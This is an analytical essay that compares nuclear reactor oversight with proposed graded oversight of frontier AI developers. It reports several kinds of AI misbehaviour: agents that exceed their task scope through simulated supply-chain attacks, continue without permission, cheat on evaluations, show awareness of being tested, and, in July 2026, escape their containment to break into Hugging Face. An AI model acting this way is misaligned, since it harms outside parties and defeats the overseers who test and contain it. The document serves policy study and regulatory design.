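In October 2010, a valve in a cooling system at Browns Ferry Unit 1 in Alabama failed to open. The NRC issued a final Red finding for the failure in May 2011. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, attributed the failure to a manufacturing defect. Such a defect would have ruled out a finding if normal checks could not have revealed it, but the NRC held that adequate testing would have revealed this one.

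Under the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection for Repetitive Degraded Cornerstones, Multiple Degraded Cornerstones, Multiple Yellow Inputs* (2011), issued that February, one Red input was enough to move a plant to Column 4, so escalation was immediate once the finding was Red. The NRC spent the seven months before that determining the failure's safety significance, less time than its current 255-day target allows.

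It is less clear that the response fit the problem. When a valve fails without anyone noticing, there is good reason to inspect well beyond it, because the plant's tests may be missing other faults. But the averages for the site's three reactors suggest that Unit 1's placement in Column 4 reflected its equipment more than its management. All three had the same owner, yet Units 2 and 3 averaged 1.28 and 1.22, near the national figure, while Unit 1 averaged 1.60. By August 2017, Unit 1 had left Column 4, and all three units were in Column 2 because of a security finding from that spring.

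### Arkansas Nuclear One: two Yellow findings

On March 31, 2013, a temporary lifting rig collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One and dropped the stator, the heavy stationary part of Unit 1's main generator. The accident killed a worker and disrupted both units. A later finding concerned the site's protection against floods. The NRC listed these inputs for the plant in August 2017:

| Input | Units | Counted from |
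|---|---|---|
| Yellow finding, initiating events | 1 and 2 | First quarter of 2014 |
| Greater-than-Green security finding | 1 and 2 | First quarter of 2014 |
| Yellow finding, mitigating systems | 1 and 2 | Third quarter of 2014 |
| White finding, mitigating systems | 2 | Fourth quarter of 2016 |

The stator fell in March 2013, but inspectors did not present the finding until the first quarter of 2014. Even with backdating, the finding counted only from that January, nine months after the accident. The fall was obvious without an inspection, but it took time to investigate the cause and estimate how close the accident had brought each reactor to core damage.

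The NRC had first proposed a Red finding for Unit 1, but the owner, Entergy, contested the assessment, and the NRC settled on Yellow for both units. A Red finding would have put Unit 1 in Column 4 from January 2014. With a Yellow finding, it entered Column 4 only in July, when the flood protection finding began to overlap. The disagreement over the risk estimate thus delayed the strongest inspection by half a year on the NRC's backdated timeline, and by longer in practice, because the NRC still had to assign the flood finding a final color.

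The response fits the evidence better here than at Browns Ferry. A failed lift and poor flood protection have little in common technically, so finding both at one site makes a weakness in the site's management more plausible. Both units were still in Column 4 three years after they had qualified for it, and Unit 2 had received a new White finding in the meantime. They returned to normal oversight in 2018. That is a long time for a plant to remain in a column reserved for serious problems, but the new finding suggests the NRC was right not to hurry.

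### Pilgrim: Column 4 without a serious finding

The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts reached Column 4 without any input worse than White. Two of its indicators for initiating events turned White in the third and fourth quarters of 2013, and two White inputs were then enough to degrade a cornerstone. The NRC kept both problems open through companion findings, and a White finding about safety equipment followed in the first quarter of 2015. That was the sixth consecutive quarter with a degraded cornerstone, the earliest at which the rule on repeated problems could apply. It came about 18 months after the first White input.

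Entergy also owned Pilgrim, and announced in October 2015 that it would close the plant. Pilgrim was still in Column 4 in August 2017 and closed permanently in 2019. The process works partly by giving an owner reasons to invest in getting back to Column 1. An owner that expects to close a plant in a few years has less to gain from new equipment or a long effort to change habits. The NRC can still insist on safe operation and order a shutdown, but it has less leverage over such an owner in the steps between inspection and closure.

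Under the 2026 rules, Pilgrim would never have left Column 2. Its inputs would have led to procedure 95001, which takes days, instead of an examination of the whole organization. The staff could defend that result on risk grounds, since several White inputs may add up to less than one Yellow. But Pilgrim's problem was repeated trouble, which the old rule was designed to catch. The single bad valve at Browns Ferry would still put that plant in Column 4 today. A plant like Pilgrim would now get the organization-wide examination only if NRC managers decided to depart from the matrix, and they have not added oversight that way since at least 2015.

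## What could be measured at AI developers in place of core damage frequency

The NRC based its responses to Browns Ferry and Arkansas Nuclear One on its estimates of how much each failure had raised the chance of core damage. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, might switch off a misuse filter by mistake, give an AI agent more access than it intended, or protect a model's files badly. There is no accepted way to calculate how much such a lapse adds to the risk of serious harm, so a regulator would need another measure to grade it.

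### Why ΔCDF can grade a finding

The NRC can calculate ΔCDF because five conditions hold at least roughly. Core damage is clearly defined, since it is the same physical event at any reactor. Analysts can lay out the paths to it in event trees. They have decades of records on grid failures, broken pumps and stuck valves to use in those trees. An increase of 10⁻⁵ a year means about the same at any plant. And an analyst can run a plant's model twice, once with a pump working and once with it shut off, and subtract one result from the other.

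The subtraction makes a risk model useful for grading because it isolates the effect of one deficiency and removes some of the model's errors. If the analyst has misjudged a risk unrelated to the pump, the mistake appears in both runs and cancels out.

Reactors do not meet these conditions perfectly either. Disputed assumptions about pump B could change the ΔCDF of the same 30-day outage by a factor of about 30, moving it from Green to Yellow, and the NRC cannot calculate ΔCDF for security findings. An AI measure could therefore be far from perfect and still be useful, provided it reliably separated trivial lapses from dangerous ones.

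### Capability thresholds

Developers already test new models for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open up new ones. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws across hardened systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, at that level. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

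A capability level, like the amount of radioactive fuel in a reactor, indicates how bad an accident could be. A high level is a good reason to build stronger barriers, but the level does not change when a barrier fails. If OpenAI's filter against cyberattacks stopped working for a week, Astra would be at Critical before, during and after the outage, and the subtraction would give zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also points out that developers who measure only capability cannot tell how much their safeguards reduce the risk.

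The levels are also hard to compare, because each developer writes its own and much depends on the wording. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but failed against fully hardened ones. Both routes to Critical involve hardened systems. OpenAI may have had other evidence or used a looser meaning of "hardened", so OpenAI's judgment and Irregular's can both be right. Anthropic (2026) concluded in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Neither company's label shows how far a model is from the threshold, and nobody can place Critical in cybersecurity and CB-2 on one scale.

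### How often a model exceeds its authority

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured something closer to a failure rate. It counted the test runs in which an AI agent, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the victim later installs) on targets outside the scope of its task. A pre-release version of Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks were all simulated, and UK AISI tested Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Socket reports that in outside tests Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then continued without receiving it.

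This kind of rate resembles the NRC's scram rate. If testers ran the same tasks with the classifiers on, the difference between the two rates would measure how much the classifiers help in that setting, and a regulator could use that difference to grade a classifier outage.

But the rate depends on the test as much as on the model. OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company cites this as evidence that Astra is better at staying within its authorized scope. Astra did much worse than Sol in the other test, but both results can be correct because ordinary coding work offers few occasions to attack anyone. A regulator that relied on either test alone could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model needs more oversight.

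UK AISI's figures also mix willingness with skill, since an attack counts only if the agent completes it. In Irregular's tests, Astra had an average success rate of 100% and Sol 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 100% and 94% in simulated network attacks. Those gaps look too small to explain why UK AISI's rate for Astra was more than four times its rate for Sol. But Irregular's tasks were different from UK AISI's, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from greater skill.

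Even a stable rate would cover only the beginning of an accident. UK AISI in effect measured how often an upset occurs with one safety system turned off. To estimate harm, analysts would also need to know how often people use the model in similar situations, whether monitoring would stop the attack, and how much damage it would do.

### One model, three time horizons

Scoring rules can matter as much as the choice of tasks. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task,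 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference that would span more than one full color on the NRC's scale. The interval for the middle estimate is wide, from less than two working days to more than five working years, because discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. The lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

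The estimates for pump B varied just as widely, but they differed over facts that an investigation can narrow down, such as how long the valve was shut. METR's three figures come from the same runs and differ because they are based on different rules for what counts as success. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not settle which rule is right. Counting cheating as failure understates what a model could do if it solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do.

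METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That judgment seems sensible, but a regulator would want a metric so that such decisions did not rest on expert judgment alone. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

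Another problem is that models can recognize tests, so a model that behaves well in one may be safe or may have noticed that it was being tested. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, and OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its own alignment results. A pump works the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but people may behave differently, which is a good reason for NRC inspectors to visit at times that are hard to predict.

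METR found Sol's misbehavior partly reassuring because it was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR warned that it could become more worried about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator could hardly set fixed thresholds for observed misbehavior if both a high level and a very low one can indicate a problem.

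### Estimating the risk itself

A probabilistic risk model would link an AI system's abilities to actual harm, which test scores don't do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main attempts and reports on a workshop with 22 experts. One method, by Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts PRA to AI. Assessors work through a list of a system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting, trace how each could lead to harm, and place the result in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, much like the NRC's colors. Jackson and colleagues have also proposed a network of linked probabilities to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a set risk threshold.

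The research organization SaferAI has gone further and put numbers into its models. Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with one equation:

Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of the steps that the attacker must complete. In the scenario of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, for instance, the attackers gain higher access rights in 70% of cases, move through the network in 65%, disable the victim's files in 80% and get paid in about 30%. These four steps give a chance of about 11%, before counting other steps such as getting into the network. Analysts do much the same when they multiply probabilities along one branch of an event tree.

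The team first estimated the damage without AI, using news reports, police and government data, and figures from security companies. These inputs are much weaker evidence than a pump's failure record. To estimate the number of gangs in the ransomware scenario, the team assumed that the three largest criminal ransomware services had 150 affiliates each and that five others had 50 each. It assumed that about a third of those 700 affiliates were gangs of the right size, then narrowed the group further. Its best estimate was ten gangs, with a range from 1 to 40, before accounting for any effect of AI.

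To estimate the effect of AI, the team used two benchmarks, one of 40 hacking puzzles and one of 40 real software vulnerabilities. It asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task. Nine of the 43 experts it approached took part. Each made about 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario, discussed them with the others and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. A program then drew values at random from the ranges and combined them into a distribution of yearly damage.

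The AI available in late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average further, so part of the drop is an artifact of the method. In the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. On a scale like the NRC's, the choice of experts could then move the result by a full color. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

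The model has a defined harm, a path to it and a subtraction, but it subtracts a world without AI from a world with it. It leaves out safeguards and assumes that attackers have full access to the AI, because determined attackers can currently get around most protections. A failed safeguard therefore changes nothing in the result. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. With that factor, a lapse could have a formula like the one for pump B:

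Added damage = U × (a₁ − a₀) × days ÷ 365

Here U is the extra yearly damage if every attacker had full access, a₀ is the share of attackers who normally get past the safeguard, and a₁ is the share who do so during the lapse. If we use invented figures of $200 million for U, 5% for a₀, 60% for a₁ and 30 days for the lapse, the added damage is about $9 million. If U is ten times smaller, the added damage is about $0.9 million. If attackers could have used another developer's equally capable model instead, the lapse added almost no damage. The risk from one developer's lapse therefore depends on what its competitors have released, whereas the danger from a shut valve at one nuclear plant doesn't depend on the valves at other plants.

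Jackson and colleagues describe other weaknesses that affect the whole field. Most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modeling the connections quickly becomes impractical as factors are added, since five factors have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Estimating what attackers could do without AI will also get harder as more of them use it. Above all, nobody has been able to check models of catastrophic harm against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened.

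The NRC also faces the last problem, because it has very few core damage accidents to check its models against. It can still check parts of the models, because pumps and diesel generators fail often enough to count. AI researchers could similarly measure single steps, for example in trials that compare how people perform a task with and without AI. Such trials are expensive and cover only the AI that exists at the time. Researchers cannot realistically run one on a state's attack on a well-defended target.

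### Counting incidents and near misses

Counts of real events are less artificial than tests. The NRC makes good use of accident precursors. Ortega, whose work is covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report.

Another UK AISI test shows why that advice matters. Agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt identified the networks they could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. UK AISI gave the agents live internet access to download tools and turned off the cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, a review identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving models from another developer. In its own account of unexpected behavior in its cyber tests, UK AISI called the behavior "possible, sustained,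 and new".

Seventeen events against two is a poor basis for ranking the two developers without the number of runs for each model. The NRC divides scrams by critical hours for this reason. The rule for what counts as an event also needs care, because OpenAI distinguishes the scope in the prompt from the boundary UK AISI intended, and an agent could in principle cross one without clearly crossing the other. Nuclear regulators have had similar trouble with much simpler events, such as the disputed reactor trip at Salem.

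Near misses are even harder to measure. The NRC can weigh a precursor by its conditional core damage probability, but if an AI agent reaches an outside system and stops, nobody can calculate how close it came to causing serious harm. A near-miss count would treat that event the same as one in which the agent almost disabled a hospital.

Incident data also depends on who looks for incidents and who reports them. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues worried that developers would publicize good results and leave out failures. They also noted that records often omit which AI tools an attacker used, and that damage estimates vary widely between sources. A developer that monitors its agents closely may report more incidents than a careless one, a problem that scram counts do not have. Incident counts may still reveal a new kind of failure and help researchers correct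 their models, but a regulator should be wary of rating a developer by its number of incidents.

### Numerical limits now or later

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) argues for expressing AI risk in numbers despite the uncertainty. A forecast that AI will increase cybercrime damage tenfold can be visibly wrong within a year, while a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is almost impossible to disprove. With numbers, experts can also see exactly where they disagree, and regulators can set limits on expected harm instead of on test scores. The paper cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

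Several of the 43 works in Hatz's review also call for setting acceptable levels of risk in advance. Under one proposal, "affirmative safety", developers would have to show that certain risks stay below those levels, so the regulator would not have to prove that a model is dangerous.

Some workshop participants doubted that the evidence could support this much precision. Detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data is poor, and small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the result. Participants also noted that models cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so their results may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 paper, calls AI risk modeling nascent compared with other industries and notes that established standards also allow qualitative and semi-quantitative measures.

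The point about minimum estimates seems to me the most serious objection to a binding limit.

A developer could meet the limit because its risk model left out the most dangerous scenario, and its result would look the same as a safe developer's. The history of nuclear regulation is also a reason for patience. The NRC published its first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents in 1975, set its safety goals in 1986 and began grading inspection findings by ΔCDF only in 2000.

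Grading a lapse is easier than enforcing a limit, however. A regulator needs to know which of two lapses is worse and roughly by how much, and it can tolerate an error in the total. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about safeguards. Two risk models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same measures in the same order, which is useful in itself. Developers could therefore publish estimates in broad bands now, and regulators could use them to compare lapses well before anyone trusts the estimates enough to forbid an AI model's release.

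### Grading lapses by rule

Until then, a regulator could use deterministic thresholds, as the NRC does for lost security papers and other problems it cannot put into a risk model. AI misuse resembles nuclear security in that nobody can say how often attackers will try. Capability thresholds are useful here because they indicate how much harm could result when a safeguard fails. The table is an invented example of how a rule could combine the two.

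| What happened to the safeguard | Model below High | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| It worked, but the developer lost the records that prove it | Green | Green | White |
| It failed, but only employees could use the model | Green | White | Yellow |
| It failed while outsiders could use the model | White | Yellow | Red |

An inspector could use logs and interviews to establish most of these facts, such as whether the filter was on, who had access and for how long. They concern the developer's conduct, so they do not depend on how a model behaves when it recognizes a test. Two inspectors would also be more likely to agree on them than on a yearly damage figure.

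The choice of column still depends on capability tests, so a dispute like the one over Sol's time horizon could decide whether a lapse is rated White or Yellow. A developer would have a reason to place its models at a lower level. The columns would also become less informative as more models reached Critical, since every serious lapse would then fall in the last column.

The colors would be hard to justify at first. NRC staff had years of inspections to guide them when they set such thresholds, and they had earlier findings to test their new security scale on. No AI regulator has comparable records. A regulator also couldn't show that a Yellow for a failed filter and a Yellow for poorly protected model files represent the same danger, though it could still decide to respond to them equally strongly.

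Rules also miss whatever their writers did not foresee. If an agent escapes its limits in a way no reasonable developer could have anticipated, there may be no lapse to grade, just as an undetectable flaw in a pump produces no finding. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a 2025 paper, recommends combining the two approaches, with firm guarantees against outcomes that society considers unacceptable and probability estimates for other risks. A grading scheme could do the same. The theft of a Critical model's files could be Red regardless of the estimated risk, while the regulator could use estimates and incident records to help set the boundaries between the lower colors. If lapses graded Green repeatedly preceded serious incidents, the regulator would have evidence that it had set the Green boundary in the wrong place.

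## Applying a graded response to frontier AI developers

By December 2026, outside evaluators were working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their agreements with the companies mostly cover what the evaluators may see and publish. If they find something seriously wrong, the company still decides what to do. Governments have begun to acquire stronger powers, but the laws described below contain no equivalent of the Action Matrix, which sets out in advance how the NRC will respond to a licensee's lapse of a given color.

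### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with standing access to the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as the first. In it, Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

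A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, the nonprofit that had struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require redactions in a few areas, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but it cannot veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

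NRC regulations set a similar standard for resident inspectors, who must get the same immediate access as regular plant employees. METR has three times as many people at Anthropic as the NRC has residents at a typical plant. But it has less authority, because it works under a voluntary agreement, while a licensee that shuts out an NRC inspector breaks federal law.

OpenAI's version is narrower. The company named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning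 run, in which a model learns from rewards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That makes Goodfire's role closer to a consultant's than an inspector's.

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz praised the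 choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argued that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. The pre-approved list seems the most serious limit, because an employee with a safety concern may not want OpenAI to know about the conversation.

As late as October 5, both companies were also seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. The companies have a real interest in protecting trade secrets, but some of those secrets are directly relevant to how dangerous a model is.

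Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic are a further problem. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

### What governments can demand

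Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed an accord at the White House in September, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Because the accord is voluntary, a developer that ignores its auditor faces little consequence beyond embarrassment.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Illinois goes further with SB 315, under which outside audits begin in 2028. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and its AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors.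 These two bills could make audits more credible, but neither would by itself determine what happens after a bad audit.

The European Commission has the broadest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These steps roughly increase in severity, but the law has no color ratings or thresholds that a provider could use to predict which step the Commission will take. The Commission's powers also center on models placed on the European market, so it is harder for the Commission to act on a model still being tested in California.

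| Arrangement | Who may look | What they may demand | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's top tier | METR | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff can see | METR can publish; Anthropic decides the rest |
| OpenAI's pilots | Four assessors | Material agreed for each assessment | Assessors can report; OpenAI decides the rest |
| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to | Nothing enforceable |
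| California's transparency act | State officials | A safety framework and incident reports | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act | The Commission and its experts | Documents and access to the model | Risk reduction, restriction, recall or fines |

The US federal government already uses a severe response without any published steps leading up to it. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria (ARI, 2026). The NRC's old Watch List also had no fixed criteria. Congress has drafts to consider. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in the same week as a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

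### Proposals that borrow from nuclear inspection

Several of the works that Hatz reviewed treat the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints for overseeing AI. They call for one external body with a clear mandate, its own technical experts and a view of each model from development through use. Some would leave audits of governance and security to private firms under public supervision and reserve the most safety-critical tests for a public body. These proposals draw on the NRC's position and powers more than on its method of grading findings.

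Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues for something close to resident inspectors. A few people from an outside organization would work permanently inside each company, read its internal messages and logs, and question its executives. Leicht wants them to oversee the company as well as its models, because many serious risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before any product exists. The NRC likewise rates how a plant is run and inspects its equipment.

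Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Those claims would give inspectors a standard to apply before any law sets one. However, developers would also have a reason to claim less, so a regulator would eventually need to set minimum claims that every developer must make.

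### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is an invented example of how such ideas could fit into the structure of the Reactor Oversight Process. No agency has proposed or tested it.

An AI accident can also unfold as a sequence. A model, or someone using it, attempts something harmful. Safeguards have to block the attempt, containment has to keep it away from outside systems, and staff have to notice and stop it. Those steps suggest four cornerstones, and the fifth covers the tests a developer uses to determine which safeguards a model needs.

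| Cornerstone | What inspectors assess | A baseline sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model conduct | How often models exceed their authority in training, testing and use | Read 200 randomly chosen records of agents' work |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitors that block or flag dangerous actions | Set off a monitor with a harmless test and time the human response |
| Containment and security | Limits on what models can reach, and protection of model files | Compare one test environment's permissions with the approved plan |
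| Emergency response | Whether staff can stop a model, trace its actions and warn victims | Run an unannounced drill |
| Risk assessment | Whether capability tests and safety claims are accurate | Repeat a test that placed a model below a threshold |

The NRC's three cross-cutting areas would carry over unchanged, because they concern how people work and not what they operate.

Residents would carry out these baseline inspections all year at every developer with a model at OpenAI's High level or an equivalent. They would choose most samples by risk, as NRC inspectors do, and start with the most capable unreleased model. But some samples should be random, because nobody yet knows how common most faults are. If agents exceed their authority in 1% of tasks, a random sample of 200 records has an 87% chance of including at least one case. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 18%, so inspectors would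 need larger samples or automated searches for rare behavior.

A problem would count as a finding if it passed two tests. First, the developer must have failed to meet a legal requirement or its own published commitment, in a way it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Second, the failure must have disabled a safeguard, removed the basis for believing that the safeguard worked, or created a realistic potential for serious harm. The "realistic potential" condition comes from the NRC's test for radiation safety. It is looser than the "actual impact" that the NRC now requires for reactor equipment, but early warnings matter more to a new regulator than reducing paperwork.

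The example table in the previous section grades a failed safeguard by the model's capability and by who could use the model. Those criteria cover only harm that depends on a person with access to it. An AI agent can also cause harm on its own, so the scheme needs a second rule.

| How far the agent exceeded its limits | The developer noticed and stopped it first | Someone else noticed first, or nobody stopped it in time |
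|---|---|---|
| It stayed inside its assigned environment | Green | White |
| It reached the developer's other systems | White | Yellow |
| It reached an outside organization's systems | Yellow | Red |

If both tables apply, the finding gets the more serious color, as it does when the NRC grades radioactive releases that affect the public.

AIGI (2025), from an Oxford meeting on risk tiers, considers which safety measures should correspond to each tier. The graded response described here depends on all of a developer's open findings.

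| Column | Entry condition | Inspection | Limits on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine review | All findings Green | Baseline | None |
| 2. Review of causes | One or two White | Inspectors test the developer's explanation | The affected system stays off until repaired |
| 3. Wider check | Three White or one Yellow | Inspectors sample similar systems and interview staff | That type of training or testing stops until inspectors are satisfied |
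| 4. Whole organization | Two Yellow or one Red | A team mostly of inspectors new to the company examines how it makes decisions | No larger training run and no release of a more capable model until the team verifies written commitments |
| 5. Halt | The regulator no longer has reasonable assurance that the developer can control its models | A separate restart process | Training stops, and the developer withdraws any deployed model it cannot show to be under control |

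Three White findings lead to Column 3 here, although the NRC dropped that rule in 2026. Under the older rule, the NRC picked up repeated problems at Pilgrim, and repeated small lapses may be the only warning an AI regulator gets. The limits also start earlier than the NRC's. A reactor's license already requires the operator to shut down when important equipment is out of service for too long, so the NRC can use its colors mostly to guide inspection. AI developers have no such license conditions, so the table has to limit operations as well as guide inspection.

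### Rating the Hugging Face incident

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Guide reports that they were trying to cheat on a benchmark. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, says the attack involved over 17,000 actions. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

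Inspectors would first ask whether OpenAI had failed to meet a standard and could have prevented the failure. A developer that tests a model's ability to attack computers should expect the model to do so, so keeping it confined is a fair standard. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had to decide what to do after discovering that models were coordinating to escape their confinement. If staff knew about this coordination beforehand, the failure was clearly foreseeable. Inspectors would issue one finding, however many agents took part, because the NRC grades the deficiency and not each of its results.

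The table for failed safeguards would make the finding at most Yellow, since only employees could use the model. The second table makes it Red, because the agents reached an outside organization, Hugging Face, which reported the attack before OpenAI identified its source. OpenAI therefore enters Column 4. If OpenAI's monitors had stopped the agents before Hugging Face noticed, the finding would have been Yellow.

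OpenAI could object that the break-in caused limited lasting damage and that the test deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. The limited damage would matter little under the NRC's approach, which can rate a finding above Green even when no harm followed. The argument about reduced safeguards would be stronger if the test had left other barriers in place, because removing one safeguard for a test makes containment more important.

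### What OpenAI did

OpenAI moved to contain the agents on July 20. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, documented the incident. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on September 3, 45 days after it linked its agents to the attack.

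OpenAI stopped the work that failed, held back the largest run and let outsiders investigate. These steps resemble those in Columns 3 and 4, but OpenAI decided for itself when to end each pause. Under the scheme, an outside team would also have examined the decisions that led to the incident, and OpenAI could not have released a more capable model until the team had verified OpenAI's commitments. NRC inspectors take months to complete such an examination, so the release would almost certainly have come later.

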